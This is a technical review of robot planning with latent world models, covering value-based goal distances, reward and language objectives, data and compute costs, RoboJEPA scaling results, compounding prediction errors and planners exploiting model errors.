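A value function can estimate the steps to a goal if every step away from the goal has a reward of −1. Nobody has to label the recordings, because any recorded state can serve as a goal. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, build this estimate into the encoder itself, by defining the value of state s for goal g as

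V(s, g) = −‖enc(s) − enc(g)‖

and training it, for each recorded step that starts away from the goal, towards the target

−1 + γ·V(next state, g)

The recordings consist of random movements, so a plain average of the targets would estimate how long a randomly moving agent takes to reach the goal. The training loss therefore gives far more weight to targets that are better than the current estimate than to worse ones. If two recordings pass through the same square, and their targets put the goal 10 and 30 steps away, the plain average is 20. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate settles at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12, much closer to the shorter route.

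Destrade and colleagues trained small models, with 3.5 million parameters in all, on 1,000 random trajectories per environment. In the version that worked best, they trained the encoder on the value loss alone and then trained a predictor on its latent states. MPPI planned with the distance to the goal, exactly as in an ordinary JEPA planner. Success rates in per cent were:

| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Random mazes |
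|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Steps to the goal, ordinary distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Steps to the goal, quasi-distance | 71 | 96 | 63 |
| Steps to the goal, quasi-distance, plus prediction | 61 | 85 | 43 |

The improvement with the wall is well supported, with 200 trials in each setting. In the mazes, the success rates of 63 and 54 per cent are about 50 and 43 successes out of 80 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two training aims also seem to interfere with each other, because combining them did worse than using the value loss alone.

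The method is weakest for distant goals because pairs of distant states are rare in the training samples and discounting flattens the value far from the goal. With a γ of 0.98, one extra step changes the value by 0.82 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.13 when it is 100 steps away.

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, use only the order of events in a recording. They left LeWorldModel frozen and trained a network of 182,000 parameters to measure a new distance d between its latent states. Each training example has three moments from one recording: a starting state, a near state some steps later and a far state later still. The loss is

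max(0, m + d(start, near) − d(start, far))

which is zero once the far state is farther away than the near one by at least a margin m. On four simulated tasks, average success rose from 32.7 to 63.0 per cent. In a maze with a four-legged robot it rose from 18.0 to 58.7 per cent. On a task in which an arm moves a cube it rose from 32.0 to 63.3 per cent, although Yu and Ye also halved the planning horizon there. A three-level hierarchy of world models, with 21.6 million extra parameters, averaged 61.7 per cent on the same tasks. Much of the benefit of a hierarchy may therefore be available from a better cost.

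The new cost had to be applied to the end of the rollout. When Yu and Ye averaged it over every predicted state, success with the cube fell to 4.0 per cent. They suggest that averaging penalized the approach and the grasp, which are necessary steps but may still look far from the goal.

It is less clear how well step counts work when an arm has to touch things. In *Progress-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) trained a directed cost on the number of recorded steps between two states. On Push-T, its rank correlation with the true order of steps was 0.95, against 0.65 for LeWorldModel's latent distance. They still used latent distance to plan contact-heavy tasks. Training on step counts had improved the latent space itself, and success with the cube rose by 14.2 percentage points over LeWorldModel.

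Sommer and Schilling's learned value beat latent distance with the cube but not on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to match a target pose. With CEM, LeWorldModel and a tight tolerance, it lowered success on Reacher from 80.3 to 63.3 per cent. The planning horizon already reached those goals, so precision near the target mattered more than finding a route. Bai and Xiong, however, report that their own cost improved results on Reacher. Steps to the goal are clearly a better guide than latent distance around long detours, but for short, precise movements engineers still have to try both.

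### Rewards, and a value at the end of a short search

A reward predictor can represent preferences that no picture shows, such as running fast, using little force or accepting any of several outcomes. It needs recordings with a reward at every step, and it covers only the tasks that those rewards describe. A planner that adds up predicted rewards also ignores everything beyond its horizon, which was PlaNet's weakness.

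TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), removes this limit by adding a value estimate at the end of the rollout, as MuZero does in its tree. From latent state z(0), it scores a sequence of actions by

Σ γ^h·R(z(h), a(h)) + γ^H·Q(z(H), a(H))

with h running from 0 to H − 1. R is the predicted reward of one step, and Q estimates the total discounted reward from the last state and action onwards.

In the wall example, suppose each move gives a reward of −1, without discounting, and the planner looks two moves ahead. Two moves towards the door score −2 − 8 = −10, while pushing against the wall twice scores −2 − 10 = −12. Without Q, both plans would score −2, and the planner could not rank one above the other. If Q were exact, looking one move ahead would always be enough. Since Q is inexact, the rollout replaces part of its estimate with predicted rewards, which lets the search correct some of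 the value function's errors.

TD-MPC2 trains its encoder, dynamics, R and Q together, so it is closer to MuZero than to a planner attached to a finished model. Its latent states have to match the encoding of the next observation and also predict rewards and values. The target for Q is

r + γ·Q(next state, policy's action)

A learned policy supplies that action and some of the sequences that MPPI starts from. To keep Q from overestimating value, TD-MPC2 trains five versions of it and uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random for each target. The original system, in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), began training with a planning horizon of one step and lengthened it gradually, because plans made early in training would mostly have reflected the model's errors.

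TD-MPC2 outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, DreamerV3 and the original TD-MPC overall on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for every task. One agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks in about 33 days on a single consumer graphics card. It trained on 545 million recorded steps, all with rewards, from 240 agents that had each practised one task. A smaller agent trained on 70 tasks still needed practice with rewards on each new task, but after 20,000 steps it did about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch.

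The value estimate is only as good as the imagined state it is based on. Lindenberg and Chitta (2026), in *Valdi*, compared the values of imagined states with the values of the states that a car-racing agent reached. For a planner similar to TD-MPC, the values of the imagined states were too high, and the error was about six times as large five steps ahead as one step ahead. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lowers the value at the end of a rollout when several value networks disagree about it.

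### Goals in words

An instruction such as "put the cup on a coaster" requires no photograph of the goal and leaves irrelevant details unspecified, but the words are hard to connect to latent states. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), Barbeau, Roy and colleagues train one predictor, LAGO, for two jobs. Given an action, it predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction and a fraction such as 0.4, it predicts the latent state when 40 per cent of the remaining task is done. At every decision it predicts five of these sub-goals, and CEM looks for a rollout that passes close to them.

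The predictor learned the effects of actions from 50,000 recorded steps. It learned the meaning of instructions from 10,000 demonstrations that each had a sentence attached but did not need recorded actions. On medium-length routes through a grid world with water hazards, LAGO succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for a policy cloned from the same demonstrations. On the longest cube-moving tasks, the cloned policy did better, succeeding in 40 per cent of trials compared with 11 per cent for LAGO.

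Another approach uses a separate vision-language model to score how well each predicted image matches the instruction. Barbeau and colleagues ran such models on images from the true simulator, which gave them an advantage, and LAGO still did better. One large reward model took 451 milliseconds per image. At that speed, scoring one round of V-JEPA 2-AC's search, which has 800 candidates, would take about six minutes if they were scored one at a time.

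Strohm and colleagues added a small language network to their repaired world model without retraining the model. They trained the network on 40,000 simulated scenes, each with six pictures and a sentence for each stage of a push. When the task was only to move to a named zone, the system succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent when given a goal picture. It also went to the named zone after the team swapped the zones' positions, so it was using the words.

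Pushing an object was harder. A sentence describing the final result led to success in 4 per cent of medium and hard trials. Three sentences, one for each stage, raised this to 25 per cent, about the same as with a picture of the final result. When the sentences used nouns missing from the training data, success fell to 9 per cent on medium trials and 6 per cent on hard ones.

A planner can also do better with a written instruction than with a picture of the goal. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, whose learned score outperformed latent distance on a real arm, uses its model to generate a goal state from an instruction. On CALVIN, its planner completed 63 per cent of tasks from instructions and 57 per cent from goal pictures, while a planner using latent distance to a picture completed 31 per cent, so most of the gain came from the learned score. On the real arm, typed instructions led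 to 94 successes in 100 trials, against 85 with pictures. The paper attributes this difference to the generated goal being reachable according to the model, whereas a photograph includes details that the arm can't reproduce within the planning horizon.

### What a goal costs

CEM has no trained parameters and can move an arm given a single photograph of the goal. Replacing latent distance with an estimate of the steps to the goal requires a small extra network but no labels, as long as the recordings cover the relevant routes. LAGO needed 10,000 labelled demonstrations to use instructions, and those instructions still mostly describe where things should end up.

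A person who asks for a cup of tea also wants it upright, still hot and delivered without a collision. Someone has to turn each of these wishes into a reward, a label or an example. Hansen and colleagues suggest success labels, human preferences and human interventions as possible sources of reward, but consider their use in large-scale training an open problem. They also warn that a badly specified reward can have consequences that are hard to anticipate. For agents that learn from rewards, Barbeau and colleagues regard specifying the reward as a bigger bottleneck than model capacity. When adding a planner to a world model, specifying an objective that covers all of these wishes may well take more work than building the planner.

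## How much data, compute and engineering does the conversion need?

The data, compute and engineering required depend on whether the starting point is a world model that already accepts actions, a passive model plus some recordings with actions, or only video without recorded actions.

### Starting from a model that accepts actions

A model with an action input needs an objective and a search, but no further training. In *RoboJEPA*, the full search, a CEM planner, takes 22 lines of pseudo-code, including those that spread its work over many GPUs. Open-source packages such as *stable-worldmodel* (2026) and *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) help with the remaining engineering.

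The model may still need a little extra training to work well with the new camera or robot. *Search or Scoring?* adapted two trained world models to a simulated arm, using clips from the planner's camera. Adapting DINO-WM's 19.8 million trainable parameters took minutes, and adapting V-JEPA 2-AC's 305 million took about half an hour on a shared GPU. With CEM, the number of solved tasks rose from 75 to 82 for DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 for V-JEPA 2-AC.

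These totals overstate both models' performance, because an arm that stood still solved 69 of the tasks. On the 21 tasks where standing still failed, DINO-WM solved 13 before the extra training and 15 afterwards.

### Adding an action input to a pretrained model

*DINO-WM* (2024) gives a simple example of the second starting point. It builds on DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images. The training procedure, as *stable-worldmodel* sets it out, repeats five steps:

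1. Draw a short clip and its actions from the recordings.
2. Encode every frame with the frozen encoder.
3. Attach each encoded action to the features of its frame.
4. Predict the features of later frames.
5. Adjust the predictor to reduce the squared error.

The new predictor has about 20 million parameters. Using CEM to plan towards a goal image, DINO-WM succeeded in 92 per cent of Push-T trials. Training the predictor to reconstruct the image as well lowered success to 80 per cent. Reconstruction helped DreamerV3, but that model had to learn its latent states from scratch, whereas DINO-WM gets useful ones from DINOv2.

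Maes and colleagues do without a pretrained encoder. Their LeWorldModel learns an encoder of 5 million parameters and a predictor of 10 million together, in a few hours on one graphics processor. The recordings need actions but no rewards. Joint training can collapse, because an encoder that turns every image into the same vector makes prediction trivially easy. To prevent this, the training loss has a second term:

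L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve. If the latent states are all identical, their values form a single spike, which gets a large penalty. Engineers only have to tune λ, which is 0.1 by default. PLDM, the earlier design that also learns its encoder from pixels, has six settings to tune.

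LeWorldModel's recordings have to cover the environment's dynamics well. Even then, a model that uses little compute can miss important details, such as the small objects in SLIM.

The table sets these two systems beside three larger ones:

| System | Pretraining without actions | Data with actions | Parameters trained on that data | Reported training effort | Choice of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
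| DINO-WM | Still images (DINOv2) | Recordings of each task | About 20 million | Minutes to adapt to a new simulator | CEM, goal picture | 92% on Push-T |
| LeWorldModel | None | Recordings of each task | 15 million | A few hours on one graphics processor | CEM, goal picture | 98% on Push-T, as measured by Strohm and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours | About 300 million | Half an hour to adapt to a new simulator | CEM, three goal pictures | Picks up and places a cup in 80% of trials |
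| Dreamer 4 | None | 2,541 hours | About 2 billion | 256 to 1,024 TPU v5p chips | Trained policy, no search | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% of episodes |
| RoboJEPA, largest version | Video (V-JEPA 2.1) | 6,692 hours | 8.4 billion | About 10²³ operations | CEM, one goal picture | Grasps in 67%, picks and places in 27% of trials |

V-JEPA 2-AC's robot recordings total less than 0.01 per cent of the hours of video used in pretraining. *RoboJEPA* puts the total even lower, at about 26 hours. V-JEPA 2-AC's new predictor has about 30 per cent as many parameters as its encoder. RoboJEPA's largest predictor has four times as many parameters as its encoder, and it was trained on more than 100 times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC. Dreamer 4 used the same recordings in all three of its phases, so it has no passive stage to compare.

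### Starting from video without action labels

Most video on the internet shows people doing things without any record of the commands that a robot would need. A model can still learn a set of latent actions, which are labels that it invents for whatever changed between two frames. Two networks learn together:

c = I(frame t, frame t+1)
predicted frame t+1 = P(frame t, c)

The first network, I, takes both frames as input and encodes the change between them as a code c. The second, P, receives only the earlier frame and the code. If there are only four codes, they cannot encode the whole next frame, so they have to capture the most useful distinctions. In videos of the cup, the codes might mean "moves left", "moves right", "moves away" and "stays put". P is then an action-conditioned world model whose actions are the four codes. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned eight latent actions this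 way from videos of platform games.

Latent actions reduce the need for labelled recordings but don't remove it, because a robot arm can't execute code 3. Someone still has to record some pushes with known commands, run I on them, and find out which code each command produces. If 45 of 50 pushes to the left get code 3, the planner can translate code 3 as "push left".

Codes can also capture the wrong thing. If people walk past behind the table, their movement may change more of the picture than the cup does, and the codes will then describe the people. Codes can also confuse actions with chance, because the input to I includes the outcome. If the same shove sometimes knocks the cup over and sometimes doesn't, the codes may separate "falls" from "stays up" instead of one push from another, and the planner would treat a chance outcome as something it can choose. The two-box example had a similar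 flaw.

The main alternative to latent actions is to record the actions for part of the data, as in the VPT and Dreamer 4 experiments. Robots already log their commands, so latent actions are most attractive for video of people, which has no such log.

### Which design choices matter?

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, started from DINO-WM and varied one design choice at a time. They used simulated mazes and arms as well as the robot recordings in Droid. Their recommended settings differ between simple simulations and real robots:

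| Choice | Simulated navigation | Real robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
| Longest rollout in training | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |
| Search | CEM, squared distance | CEM, squared distance |

DINO's image encoders clearly beat V-JEPA's video encoders of the same size. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so that a moving cup changes only a few patches of the image and the predictor has less to learn.

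Models trained with two frames of context did much better than those trained with one, because a single frame doesn't show speed. Very long contexts hurt performance, partly because they leave fewer distinct clips to train on. Adding readings of the robot's own position also helped consistently. Without them, one simulated arm got close to its goal and then wavered around it, because the last small movements hardly changed the image features.

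Training on longer rollouts involves a trade-off. Suppose a model adds an error of 1 at each step and multiplies the error already present by 1.3. After five steps, its error is

1 + 1.3 + 1.3² + 1.3³ + 1.3⁴ = 9.0

Training a model on its own predictions might raise the new error per step to 1.2 but lower the multiplier to 1.1, which gives a total error of 7.3 after five steps. After two steps, however, the first model still has the lower error, 2.3 against 2.5. In simulation, where the dynamics are simple, the best models were trained on two-step rollouts. On Droid, the best were trained on six-step rollouts.

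A larger encoder or a deeper predictor didn't help in simulation but did on Droid. A team that tests only in simple simulators could therefore wrongly conclude that small models are enough.

The combined improvements helped modestly. Compared with DINO-WM, success rose from 64.1 to 78.8 per cent on a task with a wall and from 66.0 to 70.2 per cent on Push-T. (The much higher Push-T figures in the budget table come from other test set-ups.) On real robot data, a score for how closely the planner's actions matched those in 16 videos of a Franka arm rose from 39.4 to 48.2, while V-JEPA 2-AC scored 42.9. The planner did not control a real arm in this test. On a simulated placing task, V-JEPA 2-AC scored 33.1 per cent and the new model 30.7 per cent, with no detectable difference between them.

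### RoboJEPA and the price of a capable model

*RoboJEPA*, published in October 2026 by a team mostly from Meta, tested the conversion at large scale. The team combined 23 public datasets from 12 robot platforms, with 2.87 million episodes and 15,022 hours of video. The data include 6,692 hours of recorded actions, or more than three years of robot operation at 2,000 working hours a year.

A single robot arm might need seven numbers per step and a humanoid 25, so the team padded every action to 64 numbers. They gave each of 26 robot and command formats its own small input layer, and all of them share the rest of the model. Droid appears in six formats, such as hand positions and joint velocities, because describing the same movement in several ways improved the model without using more compute.

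The predictors range from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, all on the same frozen encoder, and their training took between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² floating-point operations. The team tested each one on unfamiliar scenes, by comparing nine-step rollouts with the features of what really happened. The lowest error L that any model size reached with compute C follows the law

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

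E is the error that remains however much compute is used, and the other constants describe how fast the rest shrinks. The law's exponent changes with compute, whereas an ordinary power law's is fixed. The team fitted the law to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the two larger models. On Droid, its predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

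With the constants for Droid (E = 0.218, α = 1.91, γ = 0.02308), a tenfold increase in compute from 10²⁰ operations removes 46 per cent of the reducible error, and the next tenfold increase removes 58 per cent. By 10²² operations, reducible error is less than a tenth of the total, so more compute on the same recordings would lower the total only slightly under this training recipe. The team expects that further progress will need more varied data.

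Prediction error says little about what a robot can do, so the team also ran the models as planners in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. The abilities appeared one after another:

| Ability in the simulated kitchen | Training compute (operations) | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 10²⁰ | 70 |
| Do so while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Reach around an obstacle | 10²¹, levelling off at 10²² | 700 to 7,000 |
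| Push an object towards a target | 10²² | 7,000 |

The last column assumes that an H100 graphics processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, reaching would cost about $170 and pushing about $17,000. The longest training run would take 66,000 hours and cost about $165,000. These amounts exclude failed attempts, salaries and data collection.

The threshold for pushing is also generous. The test counted any movement of the object towards its target as a success, and the planner only had to push a bag of flour 10 to 15 cm, roughly straight ahead. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters managed it, so the effects of size and compute are hard to separate.

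### Training on ten-step rollouts

At first, larger models were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle. The model with 300 million parameters ended up closer to the goal than the one with a billion. The planner searched five steps ahead, but the models had been trained on rollouts of only two steps.

The team therefore lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps and added higher-resolution images, but only for the final stage of training. For the largest model, each training step in that stage took 3.3 times as much compute as an earlier one. If the stage lasted the usual 5,000 training steps, it used about 5 per cent of the model's total compute.

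This made prediction error level off at a lower value, and results on the obstacle task began to improve steadily with compute. Models below 300 million parameters still got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. The longer rollouts helped only in runs of about 10²¹ operations or more. Rollout length and image resolution changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but six-step rollouts also helped in Terver and colleagues' work, which suggests that length mattered.

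### Results on a real arm

The team then tested the models on a Franka arm with a single picture of the final state as the goal. For comparison, they ran two policies that take instructions in words, π0-FAST and π0.5, both trained further on Droid. The success rates were:

| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
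| RoboJEPA, 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. The largest models also recovered more often after approaching an object badly.

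The gain in pick-and-place is much less certain. The protocol specified 30 episodes per model and task, so 17 and 27 per cent are about five and eight successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Some of the published percentages don't match a whole number of successes in 30 episodes, so the number of episodes must have varied.)

π0.5 picked and placed objects about twice as often as the largest RoboJEPA model but never completed the lifting task. The team suspects that this is because Droid consists mostly of pick-and-place and rarely uses the word "lift". A planner with a goal picture doesn't depend on the wording of its training data. The policies received a different kind of goal and used a different controller, however, so the table can't settle whether planning or imitation is better.

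V-JEPA 2-AC had higher pick-and-place success rates when given three goal pictures, but its retrained version never succeeded with only the final picture. RoboJEPA's 27 per cent with only the final picture is therefore probably real progress, though the laboratories and tasks differ. Even so, training on over a hundred times as much robot data helped less than a person's photographs of two intermediate stages.

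### Engineering outside the model

Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents V-JEPA 2 as a model for "zero-shot robot planning" in new environments. "Zero-shot" means the model needs no further training at the new site, but other work is still required.

Some of the engineering for RoboJEPA went into preparing the data. Two of the datasets recorded only the angles of the robot's joints, so RoboJEPA had to calculate the hand's position from a geometric model of each arm. In one of them, some joints also needed a 90-degree correction because their zero point was different. A high reading meant open for some grippers and closed for others. Frame rates ranged from one to 60 per second, and one dataset stored some of its images with red and blue swapped. A mistake in any of these conversions would teach the model the wrong effects of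 actions.

The choice of encoder also slowed the team. With V-JEPA 2, larger predictors often collapsed and adding data made training unstable. Switching to V-JEPA 2.1 solved the problem. The two encoders are about equally good at classifying images and videos, but the newer one scores about twice as high at outlining objects (47.9 against 24.4) and makes half the error in judging depth. The team suspects that a robot's world model needs this spatial detail most, which fits Terver and colleagues' preference for DINO. For their comparison, Terver and colleagues also had to fix a bug in the rollout loss in V-JEPA 2-AC's published code and retrain the model.

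On the robot, the team simplified the planner's job by having it choose only the hand's movement in three dimensions and the gripper's opening. The hand's orientation stays fixed, so the robot can't tilt a cup to pour from it or turn the gripper to fit a narrow handle. After each command, the controller waits until the arm has finished moving before it takes the next picture. This keeps the real movement close to the one the model predicted, but it rules out tasks that need a quick reaction, such as catching a rolling cup.

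As with V-JEPA 2-AC, the cameras required extra engineering. The model receives images from one camera beside the arm and one on its wrist, but on the real robot the planner compares only the side view with the goal. In the simulator, the planner compares both views, and the standard controller could leave the hand slightly rotated. The wrist camera then pointed in the wrong direction and its image no longer matched the goal, so the team wrote a controller that also corrects the rotation.

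The largest model needs a GPU cluster connected to the robot to plan within several seconds. The software that speeds up the model's predictions originally needed 15 to 20 minutes of preparation when the robot started. Compiling 54 programs in advance cut the start-up time to about 1.5 seconds for the billion-parameter version. This compilation takes 40 to 60 minutes on several GPUs and has to be repeated for every new version of the model.

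## What goes wrong when a planner searches an imperfect model?

Every learned world model makes errors, and planning can magnify them in two ways. In a rollout, each prediction starts from the previous one, so small errors compound. The search then picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, often from thousands, which favours plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

### How errors compound

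Suppose a model misplaces the cup by 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction, and each step also multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the total error in millimetres is

1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)

| Effect of each step on earlier errors | g | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them | 0.8 | 3.4 mm | 4.9 mm |
| Leaves them unchanged | 1.0 | 5 mm | 20 mm |
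| Enlarges them a little | 1.1 | 6.1 mm | 57 mm |
| Enlarges them a lot | 1.3 | 9.0 mm | 630 mm |

Errors shrink when the arm pushes the cup into a corner, because many slightly different pushes leave it in the same place. They grow when a push lands off-centre and turns the cup, so the next push lands further off-centre. The one-step error is 1 mm in every row, so a test of single predictions would not reveal the difference.

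When Strohm and colleagues doubled LeWorldModel's planning horizon on Push-T from five steps, the length used in training, to ten, the success rate fell from 98 to 53 per cent. Compounding prediction errors were probably not the only cause, because the planner carried out each plan in full and so also went twice as long without a new observation.

### Shortening the chain of predictions

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much replanning helps. They used CEM on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, with a predictor built on V-JEPA 2.1's features. The goal was a picture of the finished task, which took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. In one condition, the planner saw only the first image and continued from its own predictions. In the other, it replanned from a new image after every step:

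| | 5-step rollouts | 30-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| First image only | 23% | 36% |
| New image after every step | 30% | 52% |

Replanning corrects the starting point of the next plan, but it does not make it easier to plan toward a distant goal. If every candidate plan ends far from the goal, the good ones hardly look closer to it than the bad ones. When Alrasheed and colleagues supplied sub-goals five steps ahead, the success rate with short rollouts and replanning rose from 30 to 76 per cent. But they took these sub-goals from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a robot would not normally have.

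Training on longer rollouts helped up to a point. A model trained on single predictions ranked an expert's actions above at least 90 per cent of random alternatives for targets up to five steps away. Training on five-step rollouts extended that limit to ten steps, but training on 20-step rollouts brought no further gain. RoboJEPA's ten-step training rollouts also helped its planner, but only in the larger training runs.

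Another remedy is to predict in longer steps. To look two seconds ahead, the two-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* needs up to 16 predictions from its low-level model but only one from its high-level model. The high-level model was less accurate than the low-level model up to one second ahead, but more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. On the longest routes through unfamiliar mazes, adding the high level raised the success rate from 44 to 83 per cent. Compressing small movements into macro-actions was essential, because a high-level planner that searched over the uncompressed movements succeeded in only 37 per cent of trials.

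*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each time scale its own latent space as well. The lowest level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level encodes the latent states of the level below and predicts twice as far ahead per step. As in the two-level planner, the first state each level predicts becomes the sub-goal for the level below.

The hierarchical model was tested on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze that the model sees from above. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the posture of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. The success rate rose from 18 per cent with LeWorldModel alone to 73 per cent with three levels. A version with three time scales but a single latent space reached slightly more than half that rate, so the separate spaces helped. In the lowest space, all distant places look about equally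 far from the goal, while at higher levels the distance rises smoothly along the corridors.

Hierarchical models need long recordings, however. Push-T's episodes are so short that a three-level model could train on only 58 per cent as many transitions as LeWorldModel, and it performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues also planned movements for scenes from Droid, and planning with two levels matched the recorded movements better than planning with one. They have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot.

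### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose 1,000 plans would all leave the cup 10 cm from the coaster, and the model's estimates of that distance are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The lowest of ten estimates will average about 6.9 cm, the lowest of 100 about 5.0 cm, and the lowest of all 1,000 about 3.5 cm. The cup still ends up 10 cm away whichever plan the planner picks. The lowest estimate is the one with the most favourable error, and a larger pool tends to contain more extreme errors.

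In practice, some plans really are better than others. The table below compares two models, with all distances in centimetres. For the noisy model, the true distances also vary with a standard deviation of 2, so half of a plan's apparent advantage is real. The flawed model predicts the distance exactly for most plans but is badly wrong about one in 500. For example, it might predict that the cup can slide through a laptop. It predicts a distance of 0 for these plans, although they leave the cup 10 cm away.

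| Candidates | Noisy model: predicted distance of the chosen plan | Noisy model: true distance | Flawed model: true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 9.1 |

With the noisy model, a larger search makes the prediction more optimistic, but the chosen plan still improves. With the flawed model, more search helps at first and then hurts, because the planner eventually finds a flawed plan and ranks it above every sound one. CEM can make this worse by drawing its next batch of candidates around the flawed plan. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that planning inside a learned model "actively searches for model errors".

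This is model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by comparing policies. If J is the expected total discounted reward, a model is exploitable when two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) but J_world(π) < J_world(π′)

The paper proves that if the set of policies is large enough to include small variations in every direction, the model reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies, unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem does not imply that a planner will find such a pair, or that the wrong policy will perform much worse. The paper also derives a safe horizon within which small reversals may occur but larger ones cannot.

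### When more search makes plans worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured exploitation by executing a planner's current plan after every round of CEM. One test used DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which a dot has to pass through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the planner failed on 52 per cent of the problems it had solved in some earlier round.

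As the search went on, the predictions became a worse guide to which plan was better. The true difference in cost between two candidate plans averaged 85 per cent of the predicted difference at round 10, and 44 per cent at round 20.

Much of the trouble on Wall came from faulty data. In the released recordings, the dot moves twice as far in the images as in the position readings, so the model underestimates how far an action moves it. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. But Tian and colleagues also found trouble elsewhere. Of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

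*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes CEM as fairly robust to model error. In its test on a simple maze, plans from gradient descent looked far better in the model than in the simulator, while CEM's plans looked almost the same in both. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems with CEM and DINO-WM in that maze, but the same combination failed badly on Wall. CEM's robustness therefore seems to depend on the task and the training data.

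### CriticJEPA: choosing plans and improving them

A planner can use a world model to compare finished plans or to work out how to improve one. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) shows that a model can remain useful for comparing plans after it stops being useful for improving them.

They froze a three-level H-JEPA model of AntMaze, whose planner improves its plans by gradient descent. They saved the simulator's state at 720 moments when the planner was about to replan. From each state, they executed the plan that the search had reached after different numbers of gradient steps. The error is the squared latent distance from the current sub-goal at the end of the executed movement:

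| Gradient steps | Executed error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Almost all of the real improvement came in the first ten steps. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between executed and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. By the end, the model predicted an error of about 6.7, less than a third of the executed error.

A short calculation explains why. Let ε(a) be the model's optimism about plan a, meaning its true cost minus its predicted cost. Each gradient step then moves the plan in the direction

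−∇C_predicted = −∇C_true + ∇ε

The first term on the right measures how much the plan improves, and the second measures how much more the model underestimates its cost. Once the real improvements run out, the search can still lower the predicted cost by finding plans whose cost the model underestimates by more. Ranking a fixed set of plans is easier, because their order is still correct if the model underestimates all their costs by the same amount.

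To test the model's rankings, the team executed eight plans from each of three sources at 300 saved states. A random pick would be the best of the eight plans 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and true ranks | Model picked the best plan | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
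| Recordings from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same frozen model ranked recorded actions usefully but ranked the results of its own search no better than chance. One reason may be that the search results all have low predicted costs, which leaves little difference to rank them by. The recorded actions were the easiest to rank but gave the worst results, because the team had matched them to the starting state but not to the goal.

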